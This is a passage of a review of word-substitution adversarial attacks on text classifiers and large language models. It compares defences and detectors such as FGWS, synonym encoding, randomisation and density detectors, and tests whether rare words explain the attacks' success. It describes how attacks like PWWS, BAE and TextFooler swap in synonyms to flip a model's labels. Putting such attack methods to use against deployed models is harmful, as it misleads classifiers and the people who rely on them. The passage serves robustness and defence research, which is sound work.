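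Most robust training ignores word counts. FreeLB++, the strongest defence in most of Li and colleagues' tests, shifts word vectors in whatever direction raises the loss, with no fixed limit on the distance, and trains the model on the result. It doesn't use synonyms. BERT trained this way scored 51.5% on AG News under TextFooler, higher than DNE did with the attacker's own synonym lists, and its accuracy on unaltered texts rose from 94.5% to 95.1%. A model can evidently become much harder to attack without being deliberately trained on rare words.

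*SemRoDe* (2024) still generates attacked texts during training, but teaches the model to represent them like normal ones. This also made BERT more robust to inserted characters, even though it had not been trained on them.

The newest methods limit how sharply a model can react to any change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) does this with growth bound matrices (GBM), which cap the slope of the model's output with respect to its input. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also cap the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes:

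change in output i ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Here δ is the change in the input vectors, M contains the upper bounds on slope, and T contains the upper bounds on curvature. Training adds the totals of M and T to the loss as penalties to keep both small. The inequality also makes it possible to certify, or guarantee, that no swap within a given range can change the answer.

Bouri and colleagues test only CNNs and LSTMs. On IMDb, a bidirectional LSTM scored 86.1% under the PWWS attack with the defence and 0.2% without it. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than one percentage point for the LSTM and by about ten for the CNN.

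The reported lead over earlier methods may reflect a difference in how accuracy was calculated. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, the CNN scored 88.6% under the PWWS attack but only 63.3% on unaltered texts. This is possible because Bouri and colleagues calculate accuracy under attack using only the texts the model classified correctly beforehand. Every rival defence in their comparison scored lower under attack than on unaltered texts, as would be expected if the rivals' figures covered all texts. If they do, GBM's comparable score is about 91% (66.2% divided by its 72.8% accuracy on unaltered texts), and the newer method has no lead on that test.

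## Can attacks be detected or undone by looking for rare words?

Replacing the rare words in a text with common synonyms reveals many word-level attacks and often restores the correct label. This method works best against PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet. It misses many BAE attacks, and detectors that don't use word frequency usually outperform it. These results come from small classifiers, mostly CNNs, LSTMs, BERT and RoBERTa.

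### Frequency-guided word substitutions

Mozes and colleagues turned the frequency gap they had measured into a detector called frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). It works in four steps:

1. Find every word whose log frequency in the training set is below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these words, gather its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings (six neighbours for IMDb, eight for SST-2).
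3. Replace the word with the most frequent of these candidates, unless the word itself is at least as frequent.
4. Run the model on both versions and flag the text if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

Here X is the text as received, X′ is the version with common words substituted in, y is the label the model gave to X, and f(·)_y is the model's confidence in that label. Mozes and colleagues chose δ by testing values on held-out texts attacked with their prioritised baseline. They set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of unaltered held-out texts.

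PWWS changed one SST-2 phrase to "impertinent odoriferous and playful", which RoBERTa rated negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaces "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which happen to be the original words. RoBERTa then rates the text positive with 99.9% confidence. FGWS flags the text because the model's confidence in "negative" has fallen by about 56 points.

FGWS can restore the original label without recovering the original word. In "first good then bothersome", the Genetic attack replaced "bothersome" with "galling", which changed RoBERTa's label from negative to positive. FGWS then replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the label returned to negative with 91.3% confidence, compared with 74.5% for the original text.

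The table shows the results for RoBERTa. Restored accuracy is the model's accuracy on the attacked texts after FGWS replaces the rare words. The F1 score combines the share of successful attacks that FGWS detects with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Restored accuracy | Attacks detected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 87.3% | 91.0% | 83.5% | 86.6 |
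| IMDb | Prioritised | 41.5% | 85.9% | 92.0% | 91.4 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 85.4 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 82.3 |
| SST-2 | Random | 87.2% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 71.0 |
| SST-2 | Prioritised | 68.9% | 84.8% | 74.7% | 80.3 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 67.7 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 74.2 |

FGWS's best F1 score, 91.4, is against the baseline attack on which Mozes and colleagues tuned it. Against the two real attacks, it scores 82 to 85 on IMDb and 68 to 74 on SST-2. In all eight tests, it still restored more accuracy than DISP, an earlier detector that needs two additional BERT models.

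FGWS also flagged 9.3% of unaltered IMDb reviews and 11.4% of unaltered SST-2 sentences. The F1 scores assume equal numbers of attacked and unaltered texts, so they understate how serious these false alarms would be in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 IMDb reviews were successful Genetic attacks. FGWS would catch about 82 of them but would also flag about 920 unaltered ones, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. With a higher γ, FGWS raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. When false alarms were limited to 1% or 5%, it detected 34% to 90% of attacks on IMDb and 32% to 67% on SST-2.

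Many false alarms come from poor synonyms. In one unaltered sentence, FGWS changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" to "new sea music", and RoBERTa's label changed from negative to positive. In a favourable IMDb review, it changed "i wholeheartedly recommend" to "i disagree recommend". Such mistakes seldom affect the label. Applying FGWS to unaltered texts changed the three models' accuracy by between −2.9 and +1.0 percentage points.

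Some attacks escape detection because their substitutes are not rare enough. On a borderline IMDb review, the Genetic attack succeeded by replacing only "old" with "ancient". "Ancient" is about 20 times rarer than "old" but still occurs about 160 times in the training set, so FGWS left the review unchanged.

### Replacing only the unseen words

FGWS might work because it replaces words that never occur in the training set. To test this, Mozes and colleagues tried a simpler method on the CNN and the LSTM. This method replaces only those words, each with a random related word from the training set. The table compares the resulting accuracies.

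| Dataset | Model | Attack | Under attack | Unseen words replaced | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | CNN | Genetic | 10.7% | 21.3% | 68.5% |
| IMDb | CNN | PWWS | 10.2% | 27.4% | 70.2% |
| IMDb | LSTM | Genetic | 1.2% | 10.9% | 54.9% |
| IMDb | LSTM | PWWS | 1.6% | 17.3% | 57.1% |
| SST-2 | CNN | Genetic | 19.6% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
| SST-2 | CNN | PWWS | 28.1% | 47.4% | 58.1% |
| SST-2 | LSTM | Genetic | 21.3% | 37.6% | 61.1% |
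| SST-2 | LSTM | PWWS | 28.6% | 49.7% | 67.2% |

The simpler method achieves only 18% to 29% of FGWS's improvement on IMDb, and 41% to 64% on SST-2, where many more substitutes are unseen. Most of the damage on IMDb therefore seems to come from words that the models had seen in training. But FGWS also inserts the most frequent candidate, while the simpler method picks one at random, so part of the gap may come from better replacements rather than from replacing more words.

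### Adding randomness

FGWS always changes a given text in the same way. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) adds randomness through a procedure called frequency-aware randomisation. The procedure selects the rare words in a text, then selects other words at random until it has selected about 30% of the text, leaving out stop words. For each selected word, it finds the 20 nearest synonyms in counter-fitted embeddings, keeps the 10 most frequent, and replaces the word with one of those at random. The frequencies come from a general word list, not from the classifier's training set.

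Randomising every text slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Bao and colleagues therefore gave BERT a second output that predicts whether a text is an attack, and randomised only the texts it flagged. They also trained the model on texts attacked with TextFooler and on randomised copies. The table shows the results against TextFooler as these measures are added one at a time.

| Version of BERT | One-line reviews, unaltered | One-line reviews, attacked | SST-2, unaltered | SST-2, attacked |
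|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.2% | 16.9% | 93.1% | 39.8% |
| With adversarial training | 85.6% | 34.6% | 92.6% | 48.8% |
| Also randomising every text | 85.0% | 72.8% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| Randomising flagged texts only | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 73.8% |

Randomisation provides most of the protection, so word frequency may explain only part of it. If the model randomly changes each version of a text before judging it, an attacker can no longer compare the versions reliably, whichever words the model inserts. Bao and colleagues found that plain randomisation also protected BERT, and that the protection grew as they replaced more words, up to 30%. Favouring frequent synonyms further improved accuracy on both attacked and unaltered texts, though they show this advantage only in graphs.

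Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, tried random changes that don't target rare words. They swapped in random synonyms, inserted random adverbs (which leaves the attacker's words in place), masked some words and had a language model fill them in, or translated the text into another language and back. A single round of these changes undid more than half of the attacks, which included misspellings and paraphrases as well as word swaps. This agrees with the masking test by Hauser and colleagues.

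### Giving synonyms the same code

The synonym encoding method removes the differences between synonyms before the model sees them. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, build the code as follows:

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word.
2. Take the next word that has no code and find up to 10 close synonyms in counter-fitted embeddings.
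3. If any of these synonyms already has a code, give the word the code of the closest one. Otherwise, let the word be its own code.
4. Give the same code to all its synonyms that don't yet have one.

If "good" comes first, for example, "decent" and "commendable" may both receive the code "good". The model trains on encoded text, in which "a commendable film" becomes "a good film", so an attack gains nothing by swapping these words. This is a milder version of the crude defence that merges all words connected by synonym links, and it reduces accuracy much less.

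On IMDb, synonym encoding raised an LSTM's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 2.2% to 77.3%, and BERT's from 40.7% to 89.3%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 0.5 points for the LSTM and 2.8 for BERT. As in other tests of defences, shared synonyms helped the defence, because Wang and colleagues drew the synonym sets for every method from the same embeddings.

They also tested whether the frequency order matters. When they shuffled the vocabulary before assigning codes, the defence became much weaker but still did better than standard training and ordinary adversarial training. Putting only the most frequent words first and leaving the rest in random order restored most of the benefit. About 5,000 words were enough for the CNN and the recurrent models, and 400 for BERT.

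That result could hold even if rare words were harmless. When a word becomes its own code, all its uncoded synonyms get the same code, so an attack gains nothing by replacing the word with one of them. If a word comes later in the order, its synonyms may already be divided among several codes. Starting with the most frequent words therefore protects the words that attacks have the most opportunities to replace.

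### Harder tests for FGWS

Mozes and colleagues tested FGWS on only two real attacks. Yoo and colleagues tested it on TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the stricter, adjusted version of TextFooler. They used four datasets and two models, BERT and RoBERTa, which gave 30 usable combinations of attack, dataset and model. They compared FGWS with two detectors that don't count words.

One is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the small language model GPT-2 finds a text. The other estimates how unusual the text looks inside the classifier. It takes the 768 numbers that BERT or RoBERTa computes just before choosing a label and compresses them to 100. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training texts of each class, leaving out outliers:

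p(z | class k) = N(μₖ, Σₖ)

Here z is the compressed list of numbers for a text, μₖ is the average for class k, and Σₖ describes how the numbers vary together. A text is suspicious if its z is improbable for the class the model predicted. This density detector needs no attacked texts for tuning, whereas Yoo and colleagues tuned FGWS on held-out examples of each attack.

In 29 of the 30 combinations, the density detector had the highest AUC, which is roughly the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked text above a random unaltered one. The exception was PWWS against BERT on SST-2, where FGWS scored 86.7% and the density detector 86.6%. The table shows the share of attacks on BERT that each detector caught when it flagged 10% of unaltered texts. The adjusted TextFooler had too few successful attacks on SST-2 to include.

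| Attack | IMDb: FGWS | IMDb: density | AG News: FGWS | AG News: density | SST-2: FGWS | SST-2: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 88.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 79.9% | 54.3% |
| TextFooler | 84.6% | 96.6% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| Adjusted TextFooler | 72.6% | 98.8% | 63.8% | 98.2% | – | – |
| BAE | 62.1% | 93.8% | 64.3% | 96.6% | 34.7% | 48.0% |

FGWS caught more attacks than the density detector in only five of the 30 combinations, all of them involving PWWS attacks. It did worst on BAE, and its AUC on BAE's SST-2 attacks was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The perplexity detector was weaker still, catching between 22% and 76% of the attacks in the table.

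Yoo and colleagues attribute FGWS's poor results on BAE and the adjusted TextFooler to its reliance on rare words, since these attacks are subtler. That can't fully explain the BAE result, because BAE's substitutes on AG News were even rarer than those of PWWS in the counts by Hauser and colleagues, yet FGWS caught far fewer BAE attacks.

A better explanation may be that FGWS can't find the words needed to undo BAE's swaps. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that PWWS and FGWS both use WordNet, so FGWS can often reverse PWWS's swaps. BAE's substitutes needn't be synonyms of the original words, so FGWS can identify a substitute as rare and still replace it with an equally misleading word.

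The adjusted TextFooler stays closer to the original meaning, so its successes are better evidence of real weaknesses in the model. On IMDb, FGWS flagged 73% of these successful attacks, compared with 10% of unaltered texts. Many of the attacks must therefore contain at least one word below the frequency threshold whose replacement makes the model less sure of the wrong label. The attacks that people wrote used substitutes only slightly rarer than the original words, so FGWS would have fewer rare words to replace.

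Yoo and colleagues also tested a stronger attack, which continued after the label changed until the model was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. For TextFooler against RoBERTa on IMDb, the density detector's AUC fell from 98.6% to 92.9%, while FGWS's rose from 88.0% to 90.5%. The stronger attack brought the model's internal features closer to those of ordinary text in the wrong class, but it presumably needed more swaps and so introduced more rare words.

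### Detectors that watch the model's reaction

Other detectors test how easily the label changes. Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, replace each word in turn with an "unknown" token and calculate:

WDR(w) = score of the predicted class − highest score among the other classes

WDR stands for word-level differential reaction, and the scores are logits, the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. A negative value means that removing w changes the label. In one example, an attack changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke", and the model's label for the review changed from negative to positive. In the original review, even removing "worst" left a WDR of +3.43. In the altered review, removing "tough" gave −3.64 and removing "silly" gave −2.75. Removing either word therefore restored the negative label, though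 neither is rare in English.

A small classifier then learns to recognise attacks from the sorted list of values. Mosca and colleagues trained it on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using IMDb reviews. Without retraining, it reached an F1 score of 88.0 on BAE's IMDb attacks, compared with 65.6 for FGWS. On AG News the scores were 81.0 and 55.8, and on one-line film reviews they were 68.5 and 29.4. FGWS caught only 18.5% of the BAE attacks on those short reviews.

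The detector by Zhang and colleagues masks each word in turn and asks RoBERTa for three words that could fill the gap. It runs the classifier on every refilled version and computes:

S = (number of versions that keep the label) / (3 × number of words)

For unaltered texts, S is nearly always close to 1, while attacked texts tend to score much lower. With BERT as the victim on AG News, this detector reached an F1 score of 98.5 against TextFooler, compared with 97.1 for WDR and 86.8 for FGWS. FGWS came closest to matching it on PWWS attacks, where it scored 90.1 and this detector scored 90.3 with a CNN as the victim on IMDb.

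Zhang and colleagues explain their result by proposing that attacked texts lie away from the region of normal language and that RoBERTa's suggestions bring them back. They also note that TextFooler's texts lie close to the boundary between two labels, so masking easily undoes the attack. The second explanation is simpler, and it applies to WDR as well.

FGWS needs much less computation than WDR or the masking detector. It runs the classifier twice per text, whereas for a 200-word review WDR needs about 200 runs and the masking detector about 600. It is also reliable against PWWS, an attack that suits it. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) re-ran FGWS on PWWS attacks with 14 combinations of model and dataset. Its accuracy was between 82% and 92% in 13 of them and 63% in the other, DistilBERT on SST-2. On one-line film reviews it beat WDR with all four models. Such figures overstate how dependable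 detectors are in general, because an attacker can also add words that set off false alarms on texts the classifier gets right.

### What detection says about the cause

An excess of rare words can identify attacks without explaining why they work. Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier to find hidden messages, and it also relied on an excess of rare synonyms, although nobody had attacked a model.

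FGWS replaces rare words with more common ones and flags a text only if the model's confidence then falls. This is a small experiment on each text, but it changes several things at once. When "smart" replaces "impertinent", the new word is more common, the text is praise again, and the attacker's chosen word is gone. Any of these changes could restore the label.

The attacker's choice of word probably matters a great deal. An attack keeps a substitute because it misleads the model in that particular text. Another word in the same place wasn't selected this way, so it will usually do less harm, whatever its frequency. Unselected rare words are often harmless, as the random-synonym baseline showed for RoBERTa. When Wang, Jin and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG News items with arbitrary words from the dictionary, their CNN lost only 2.4% in accuracy.

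The frequency hypothesis could explain why frequency-aware randomisation works better than plain randomisation, but there is another possible explanation. Attacks usually replace a word with a rarer one, so the most common synonym is a good guess at the original word. Favouring common words would therefore help to recover the original text even if the model handled rare words perfectly well.

A fairer test would exclude the original words. Researchers could take successful attacks, such as those in the public collection by Yoo and colleagues, and test replacing each inserted word with a common synonym and, separately, with a rare one. If both kinds of synonym restored the label equally often, removing the attacker's chosen word would be enough to explain the recovery. If the common synonyms restored it more often, and people judged both sets equally close in meaning, rarity would be part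 of the cause.

An attack's success in evading FGWS does not rule out rarity as the reason it works. BAE's substitutes may well have misled BERT because they were rare, even though FGWS could not find the common words that would have undone the attack.

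## Are large language models still troubled by rare wording?

Large language models still do somewhat worse on rare wording, but how much worse depends on the task. In recent tests, rare wording lowered scores by about eight percentage points on maths word problems and by less than three on judging which of two sentences is grammatical. Most of this work measures average sensitivity to rare words, and very little of it tests attacks, which search for the words that do the most damage. The tested models are also weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact losses may be out of date.

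### The same question in common and rare words

The largest losses come from *Adam's Law*, which appeared in April 2026. Its team took questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had GPT-4o-mini write 20 paraphrases of each, ten in common words and ten in rarer ones. They kept the paraphrase with the highest frequency and the one with the lowest, scoring each text by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies:

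sfreq(x) = (f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(x_K))^(1/K)

K is the number of words, and f is a word's frequency in a general word list, which is used because most developers don't publish their training data. Taking the geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms of the frequencies, which keeps one very common word from dominating the result.

Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics then compared the two paraphrases with the original. The team kept a pair only if all three were sure the meaning was the same, which left 738 of the 1,319 questions. The team built similar pairs for commonsense questions and for tasks in which a model must choose the right software tool.

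| Task | Model | Rare wording | Common wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% | 8.0 |
| Maths | GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% | 8.0 |
| Maths | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.49% | 88.75% | 8.3 |
| Commonsense | DeepSeek-V3 | 70.43% | 72.35% | 1.9 |
| Commonsense | GPT-4o-mini | 67.47% | 69.74% | 2.3 |
| Commonsense | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.30% | 77.04% | 1.7 |
| Choosing a tool | DeepSeek-V3 | 61.40% | 64.04% | 2.6 |
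| Choosing a tool | GPT-4o-mini | 60.53% | 66.67% | 6.1 |
| Choosing a tool | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.16% | 66.67% | 3.5 |

The commonsense gaps amount to 10 to 13 questions out of 575, and the tool gaps to three to seven tasks out of 114. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, although all six are in the same direction. The maths gaps, at 59 to 61 questions per model, are less likely to be due to chance.

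The maths result is also one-sided. The team reports that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it also solved the common one. Any rewording usually turns a few wrong answers right as well as a few right answers wrong, so a split of about 60 to nil is surprising, and the team doesn't explain it.

### What else differs between the two versions

GPT-4o-mini's instructions for the rare versions asked for "less common, more complex words", so complexity was part of the design. The rare maths questions averaged 6.35 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the school grade a reader needs, against 4.36 for the common ones. The scale is:

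grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

If sentence length stayed the same, a gap of two grades means about one extra syllable for every six words. Rare words tend to be long, so part of this gap reflects word rarity. But the sentences were also slightly more complex, with grammatical nesting 5.7 levels deep on average instead of 5.0.

The team plays down complexity because it correlates only weakly with frequency (−0.08 for grade level in the maths set). But a weak correlation across different questions does not rule out a consistent difference between two versions of the same question, and here the versions differ by two grades on average.

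The maths results also lack a score for the original wording. For a rough comparison, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured Llama-3.3-70B at 95% on 100 unaltered GSM8K problems. The same model scored 88.75% on the common paraphrases. Different prompts and samples could explain some of the gap, but it may also mean that paraphrasing lowers accuracy whichever words it introduces.

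For translation, the team did match sentences for complexity. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 144 pairs with equal nesting depth, translations of the common wording scored 20.8 and those of the rare wording 16.0. Across all pairs, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on the common wording in 99 of 100 target languages.

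BLEU also favours common wording, though, because it compares the model's output with a human translation of the original sentence. One rare version turned "songs from the movie" into "musical selections from the cinematic production", and a faithful translation of that phrase will share fewer words with the reference even if the model understood it perfectly. Rewording sometimes changed the meaning too. In one published example, "severe child abuse" became "intense child exploitation". The gains in translation are therefore weaker evidence about understanding than the maths scores, which depend only on the final answer.

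### Grammar with rare words

White and Arase's test of rare words avoids most of these problems. Their September 2026 benchmark, FreqBLiMP, covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in English. Each item is a pair of sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ as little as possible. An easy pair is "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

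For each contrast, they generated 1,000 pairs in each of three frequency bands. The nouns, verbs and adjectives in the three bands had median Zipf values of 4.05, 2.85 and 1.85, so the very rare words were about 160 times rarer than the common ones. The table gives the accuracy of the seven base models, which were not trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
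|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% |

The models assigned much lower probabilities to the rare sentences. The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the highest to the lowest frequencies, a factor of about 13 in probability if the logarithms are natural. Yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points.

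The splitting of rare words into more tokens doesn't explain the drop. The very rare sentences had no more words than the sentences they were paired with, but they averaged 14.0 tokens rather than 9.7. When White and Arase compared only pairs with about the same number of tokens, the average drop grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points.

They also checked how familiar the word combinations were by looking up grammatically linked pairs, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. In the common band, 17.7% of these pairs never occurred in the corpus, compared with 86.3% in the very rare band. Accuracy still fell by only 1.5 points on average. Within a band, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on the sentences with the most familiar combinations than on those with the least familiar. Unfamiliar combinations therefore seem to do some harm, but far less than one would expect if they made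 models generally unstable.

An earlier version of the work, White and Arase's *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (March 2026), separates the effect of swapping words from the effect of rarity. A program replaced words in existing sentences instead of generating new sentences. Swapping in common words lowered the four models' scores by 6.5 to 7.2 points, and using very rare words instead lowered them by only another 0.4 to 2.2. Most of the drop came from the substitution itself, probably because many of the new words fitted their sentences badly. Most studies of word-level attacks lack a comparison of this kind.

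When White and Arase generated whole sentences under tighter constraints for the later version, the gap between the original benchmark and the common band shrank to a median of 1.6 points. In the earlier version, the largest loss from rarity was 3.6 points, in agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, but in the later one, results on contrasts that depend on word endings and agreement held steady or improved slightly. Sentence construction can evidently matter as much as word rarity.

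### Where rare words do hurt

The average loss in FreqBLiMP is small, but losses are large on contrasts that require knowledge of a particular word. These large losses were clearest when White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". The table gives averages for six base models.

| What the model must know | Accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words |
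|---|---|---|
| Which noun "herself" can refer to, given its gender and position | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
| Whether a verb can be made passive | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
| Whether a verb can do without an object | 87.0% | −14.4 points |
| Whether a verb can mean causing something to happen | 93.1% | −9.2 points |
| Whether a verb form agrees with its subject, despite a distracting noun | 82.3% | +5.0 points |

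To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object, because nothing else in the sentence reveals this. Choosing between "has" and "have" only requires detecting whether the subject is plural, which the noun's ending usually shows even if the noun is unfamiliar. *LongTail-Swap* similarly suggests that if the tokenizer separates the plural "-s" from the rest of the word, a model can detect an agreement error without recognising the word.

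Rare words can remove misleading cues as well as useful ones, which probably explains the gain on the last contrast. After "who had shoved most sergeants", the wrong verb "have" sounds natural because "sergeants have" is a plausible phrase. "Zombis have" is less familiar, so the model favours the wrong verb less strongly.

People also struggle with these words. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs, mostly from contrasts where the models had done worse with rarer words. On those contrasts, when the speakers made a choice, their accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones. The share of pairs they couldn't decide doubled to 32.5%, and they cited unknown words in more than half of those undecided responses. On the same items, nine models' accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. Counting only pairs that at least two speakers had judged correctly reduced the models'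 drop from 6.7 points to 4.2.

This matters because an attack must leave a human reader's answer unchanged. An attacker who inserts "flounce" or "gasconade" may confuse the reader as well as the model. Substitutes are useful to an attacker only if people know them well and models handle them poorly, and very few of the rarest words are likely to meet both conditions.

### Why maths suffers more than grammar

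Both sets of results can hold because FreqBLiMP compares two sentences that share most of their rare words. The score depends on the difference:

margin = log P(acceptable sentence) − log P(unacceptable sentence)

A rare noun that appears in both sentences lowers both probabilities, so most of its effect cancels out. The average margin fell only slightly, from 2.70 with common words to 2.62 with very rare ones. A maths problem has no second version to cancel the effect. The model must interpret the whole text, and misreading one phrase can make its answer wrong.

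A small risk per word can add up. DeepSeek-V3 lost about 11% of the problems it could solve in common wording (1 − 63.55/71.54). Suppose that each rare version contained five rare words, an invented number, and that misreading any one of them led to a wrong answer. If the risks were independent, a misreading rate of 2.3% per word would produce this loss, since 1 − 0.977⁵ is about 11%. This per-word rate is of the same order of magnitude as FreqBLiMP's average losses, although the two percentages measure different things.

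Knowing what a word means is also separate from knowing how to use it in a sentence. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compares 429 rare words, such as "pusillanimous", with 100 common ones. It reports that after heavy compression, which stores a model's weights with less precision, small models still use rare words they can no longer define. A grammar test could miss this loss, but a maths problem that depends on the word's meaning would reveal it.

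The mathematical argument in *Adam's Law* makes the same gap visible from the other side. It writes a text's average loss, the negative log probability per token, as:

loss(x) = −ln sfreq(x) + δ + η

Here δ is the error in the model's estimates of word frequency, and η is how much context changes the words' predictability. If two paraphrases differ enough in frequency to outweigh the largest possible δ and η for both, the more common one must have the lower loss.

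That condition is hard to meet. If five words in a 25-word text become ten times rarer, ln sfreq falls by 5 × 2.3/25, or 0.46. Context routinely makes a word ten or a hundred times more predictable, which raises the natural log of its probability by 2.3 or 4.6. The proof therefore guarantees little about ordinary paraphrases, although common wording may well still have the lower loss, as it did in FreqBLiMP.

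It is harder to show that lower loss leads to better answers, and *Adam's Law* acknowledges that this link is a hypothesis rather than a theorem. The link mostly fails in FreqBLiMP, where the sentences became far less probable but the models' choices hardly changed. A model can therefore assign a text low probability and still process it correctly.

### Do larger models cope better?

*Adam's Law* cites Oh and colleagues (2024) for the finding that larger models predict rare words better. Better prediction doesn't appear to close the gap between rare and common wording, however. The *Adam's Law* team gave its maths pairs to seven sizes of Qwen2.5:

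| Parameters | Rare wording | Common wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 32.5% | 5.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 44.2% | 48.4% | 4.2 |
| 3 billion | 52.8% | 58.1% | 5.3 |
| 7 billion | 59.5% | 67.1% | 7.6 |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 69.0% | 9.0 |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 68.0% | 6.8 |
| 72 billion | 61.0% | 68.6% | 7.6 |

The gap is no smaller at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion. But the scores hardly rise over that range, which is strange for a test of school maths. Something other than ability may be limiting them, such as the prompt or the scoring. On GSM8K, Zhu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered problems from 42% to 90% by prompting it to reason step by step. The comparison is weak evidence that scale doesn't help until someone repeats it in a setting where large models score near their best.

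FreqBLiMP shows no clear trend with model size either. The larger Gemma and Qwen models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, while the larger Llama lost less.

*Adam's Law* summarises a result by He, Zeng and Jiang (2025), who found that pre-trained models performed best on later tasks when developers chose a vocabulary size that made token frequencies follow Zipf's law. This suggests that flattening token frequencies would worsen performance, even though skewed word frequencies help attacks succeed according to the frequency hypothesis. The result doesn't refute that hypothesis, because changing the vocabulary size also changes how words split into pieces, and a model that performs well on average can still have weak spots that an attacker could exploit.

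### Benchmarks rewritten with synonyms

Synonym swaps lower the scores of models much newer than BERT, even when the swaps aren't chosen to do the most damage. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite three benchmarks with synonyms and tested 23 models on the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average. GPT-5-mini dropped 9.3 points from 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped 8.8 from 84.9%. Rearranging the sentences without changing the words lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points.

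Some of these errors come from the rewriting rather than the models. In a question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, the rewriting model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which isn't the name of anything. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve technical terms, but it evidently didn't always follow them.

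If the rewriting had damaged a fixed share of the questions, most capable models would lose a similar number of points, and the results fit this explanation. The eleven models that scored above 75% on the original questions all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points, although those with known sizes range from 20 billion to more than 200 billion parameters.

Kostić and colleagues found larger losses in larger models on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of size), partly because the smallest models scored too low on the original questions to drop much further. One scored 13.3% and another 25.7%, no better than guessing among four options. On the other two benchmarks, which covered reading comprehension and clinical questions, larger models tended to lose less.

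Kostić and colleagues didn't record how common the substitutes were, so their results can't show whether rarer ones did more harm. They did publish the altered benchmarks, and their rewriting process listed each original word with its replacement. Researchers could look up how common these words are and compare the questions that models got wrong only after the rewriting with those they still got right. They would first need to remove the questions with broken terms.

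### Misspellings and rare fragments

The evidence on GPT-5.4, one of the newer models in these tests, concerns misspellings rather than synonyms. Zhu and colleagues changed one character in 10% of the words in a prompt. Replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, the fall was larger, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

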